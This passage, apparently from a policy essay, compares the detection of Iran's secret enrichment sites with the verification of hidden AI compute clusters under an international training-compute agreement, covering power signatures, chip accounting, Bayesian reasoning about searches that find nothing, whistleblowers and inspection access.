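The floor areas assume one square metre per centrifuge and 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100s, both taken from earlier estimates. Fordow's building time runs from the second half of 2007, when Iran says it began converting the site, to the planned start in 2011.

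The biggest difference is electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses roughly 800 times as much as Fordow, even on the higher estimate for Fordow, and releases nearly all of it as heat. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that enrichment produces detectable emissions or requires large, observable infrastructure, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. That is true of Natanz, but analysts could observe Fordow's infrastructure for years without being able to tell from it that the site was for enrichment. The cluster would be easier to recognise. Scher and colleagues consider data centres of that size hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, can't fully rule out a hidden site even at 100,000.

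The need for specialised parts also helps the searcher, at least for now. Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from smugglers and then learned to make the machines itself, which very few countries could do with advanced AI chips. But smuggled chips are harder to spot than smuggled centrifuge parts, because companies trade AI chips by the million while hardly anyone buys centrifuge parts.

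Civilian use causes a similar problem at the sites themselves. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues, and very few of those enrich uranium. An unlisted hall of centrifuges would be alarming anywhere, but an unlisted data centre might belong to a bank. If inspectors found AI chips there, they would still have to find out whether the owner was using them for something the agreement prohibits. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that reliably classifying what computers are doing is very difficult, even with substantial data on how their owner uses them.

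Particles let inspectors partly reconstruct what an enrichment plant has done, but a chip that has trained a prohibited model is physically much the same as one that has not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) proposes chips that keep a secure record of their own activity, but says they would need a lot more work before they could withstand a government trying to defeat them. A hidden cluster might also use older chips that don't keep such a record.

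### How much warning a discovery would give

Fordow would have needed between 5 and 24 months to make enough material for one weapon, depending on the starting material and how well its centrifuges ran. A cluster might need far less time to break an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. They estimate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, $N$ chips would perform $C$ operations in

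$$t = 7.3\ \text{days} \times \frac{16}{N} \times \frac{C}{10^{22}}$$

By this formula, 100,000 H100s would pass the proposed limit in under three hours. Finding the cluster a week after it started running would be too late to prevent the first violation, but it might still prevent many more.

A much smaller cluster could also break the limit. With 1,000 H100s, the same run would take about 12 days and need 1.3 to 1.5 MW, and a site of that size is hard to pick out from satellite images. The comparison with Fordow is therefore reassuring only if the agreement's limit is high. A run of $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times the proposed limit, would take the 100,000-chip cluster about four months and require at least 130 MW throughout. If better algorithms forced the limit down, searchers would lose much of the advantage they get from detecting heat and power use.

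Reporting rules for AI compute would also need shorter deadlines. Under the old Code 3.1, Iran could build most of Natanz before it had to report the site. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments update their lists of chip clusters at least every 90 days, which is slow when a violation can take an afternoon. It also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. The notice rule is closer to Modified Code 3.1, because governments must report before the equipment is in place.

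### What it means when a search finds nothing

Suppose a government searches a rival's territory for a secret site and comes back with nothing. How reassured it should be depends on how likely a secret site seemed beforehand ($p$) and on the chance that the search would have found one if it existed ($d$). If the search never mistakes an innocent building for a secret site, the remaining probability is

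$$P(\text{hidden site} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Whole numbers make it easier to see why. Imagine 1,000 countries, 300 of which have a secret site, so that $p = 0.3$. A search with $d = 0.8$ finds 240 of the sites and misses 60. It finds nothing in those 60 countries or in the 700 that have no secret site, so about 8 percent of the 760 countries where it finds nothing have one. With $d = 0.5$, the search misses 150 sites, and the share rises to 150 out of 850, or about 18 percent. To bring the share down to 1 percent, the search would have to find nearly 98 percent of secret sites.

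If $d$ is zero, the probability stays at 30 percent no matter how many searches find nothing. Similarly, inspections at Iran's declared sites before 2002 provided almost no evidence about Natanz.

Rivals can also disagree after the same search finds nothing. With $d = 0.8$, an observer who starts with $p$ at 5 percent ends at about 1 percent, while one who starts at 60 percent ends at 23 percent. Governments that distrust each other start with a high $p$, so they need a better search before they can accept the result.

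A second, different search would help. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheat has a 20 percent and a 5 percent chance of evading, which leaves only a 1 percent chance of evading both. But checks are often not independent. Varamin was small and its work looked like ordinary industry, which helped it escape both satellite analysts and inspectors. Once Iran had demolished the plant, neither group had much reason to look there. Multiplying the odds in such a case would greatly overstate how good the combined search was.

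### Why the known cases can't supply the detection rate

To estimate $d$, we need to know how many secret sites the searchers found and how many they missed, but the Iranian record includes only the sites they found. Calculating the success rate from those eight sites alone gives 100 percent, even if Iran had another 80 that nobody has discovered. An analyst who did this calculation in 2017 would have left out Varamin and still got 100 percent.

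The known sites were probably also easier to find than any that remain unknown. One required a huge excavation, some used equipment from a smuggling network that foreign spies had infiltrated, and others appeared in records that Israel stole. A method that works on sites like these may do worse on a site with no foreign suppliers and no archive. Finding no more sites is therefore weak evidence that none exist, unless someone has tested the method on sites it could have missed.

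The seized archive comes closest to such a measurement, because it records sites whether or not outsiders had already found them. Outsiders already knew about Fordow, knew some of what had happened at Lavizan-Shian and Marivan, and had missed Varamin. Comparing a longer list of sites with what outsiders knew could give a rough value for $d$. But Israel took only about a fifth of the archive, and the result would apply to one government's weapons programme from 20 years ago.

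Researchers could do better with data centres by testing the search directly. A utility with a complete list of the data centres in its region could withhold the list from a team of searchers and count how many they find. That would measure $d$ for sites that nobody is hiding. The rate for hidden sites would presumably be lower, and people would have to try to defeat the search to estimate it. Baker and colleagues recommend such trials for the checks they propose. Intelligence agencies may have already run similar tests, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it is hard to estimate from public information what the agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

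Accounting for chips partly avoids the problem. Harack and colleagues argue that because the supply of computing power is finite and mostly known, every chip that inspectors account for reduces the largest violation that could still be hidden. This works even if nobody knows $d$. It works less well for uranium, because a state can mine its own or, as Iran did, import some in secret. AI chips have no equivalent of a mine, although Harack and colleagues note that secret production would make the count misleading. The count still leaves on the order of a million chips unexplained.

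### Would insiders talk?

Hidden sites need people to build and run them, and some of those people may talk. Baker and colleagues propose using this through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They describe each as having "unclear effectiveness" but think all three could be ready sooner than most technical checks. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armed forces or secret government projects.

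The number of people involved is the main argument for optimism. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom AI developers had named for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. If $n$ people know about a violation and each has an independent chance $q$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

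$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 287 people and a chance of half a percent each, the result is 76 percent. With 50 people and a tenth of a percent each, it is 5 percent. These values of $q$ are invented, but they show why a government would keep the group small and choose its members carefully. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report it.

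Insiders helped expose Iran's programme. They included employees of Iran's atomic energy agency (by Rouhani's account), spies inside the Khan network and former officials who talked to the IAEA. As far as the public record shows, none used an official whistleblowing channel.

No public source credits a whistleblower with exposing Varamin in the 16 years between its demolition and the IAEA's questions, although many of the scientists, drivers and demolition workers must have known at least part of the story. Some may have talked privately to a foreign government, but nothing suggests that the information reached inspectors. This fits the distinction that Harack and colleagues draw, because they expect whistleblower programmes to fail in closed government projects like Iran's weapons work.

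At Natanz, people who knew about the building work apparently did not know that it was for centrifuges. Secrecy of this kind may be harder in a data centre, because a technician who installs AI chips can usually tell what they are, although not what they will be used to train. Foreign suppliers are also promising sources of information. Iran did not control the Khan network, and most governments that might want to hide a cluster do not control the companies that make advanced chips.

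The proposals try to make whistleblowing safer. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, a government would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the other side's inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. Staff could check their employer's declarations against what they knew, which might reveal a lie even if they did not realise they had seen a violation. Both this plan and the one by Scher and colleagues allow for rewards and asylum. As a precedent, Baker and colleagues cite the US financial regulator, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

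That precedent comes from companies subject to the laws of an open society. A government can threaten a worker's relatives, or send only people who know nothing important to the building. Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify the absence of such pressure. They also warn that a government might use its own spies to learn who had reported it. A worker who suspected this would have good reason to stay silent. Such spying is a realistic concern, since Israeli officials said the seized archive contained evidence that Iran had penetrated the IAEA.

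Interviews had mixed results in Iran. Officials gave inspectors false answers about Kalaye, and more questions would probably not have changed those answers. But the officials also had to keep their stories consistent with one another and with the physical evidence, and they failed. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing people who used to do the AI research that their proposed agreement would restrict, and tracking where those people work. Such interviews are likely to be most useful when inspectors already have chip records or measurements to check the answers against.

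### Inspecting a suspect site

Baker and colleagues list inspections of suspect sites only as a supplement to their main checks, because someone has to identify the site first. Inspectors in Iran also needed a lead, but once they had one, their inspections mattered a great deal. Western intelligence on Fordow was good, but inspectors still had to visit to establish that Iran had fitted the tunnel out for 16 cascades.

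Inspectors often had to wait for access, including about five weeks at Fordow and seven months at Marivan. Evidence could survive these delays because uranium particles last. An inspector who reached a data centre six months late might find transformers, chillers and an empty floor. This would be suspicious, but it would not show which chips had been there or what they had computed.

An AI agreement therefore needs faster access than the IAEA had in Iran. Scher and colleagues' draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which one government demands to check another's site. But a treaty deadline does not guarantee access, since Iran delayed inspections despite its legal obligations.

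Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a government refuses to cooperate, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second option is better, because governments sometimes obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who feared that foreign powers would use what UN inspectors learned about his security services to attack his regime. Iran now makes a similar argument about its bombed sites. A refusal should raise suspicion, but how much depends on what else the government might be protecting.

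Deciding in advance where AI chips may go is part of the remedy. Fordow was on a Revolutionary Guard base and Parchin is a military complex, so Iran could object to visits there on security grounds. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites, since an inspector learns few secrets by looking at the machines themselves. Governments that agreed to this would have a weaker excuse for refusing access to an ordinary data centre. But the agreement would not give inspectors access to military bases, where a government that wanted to cheat might well put its chips.
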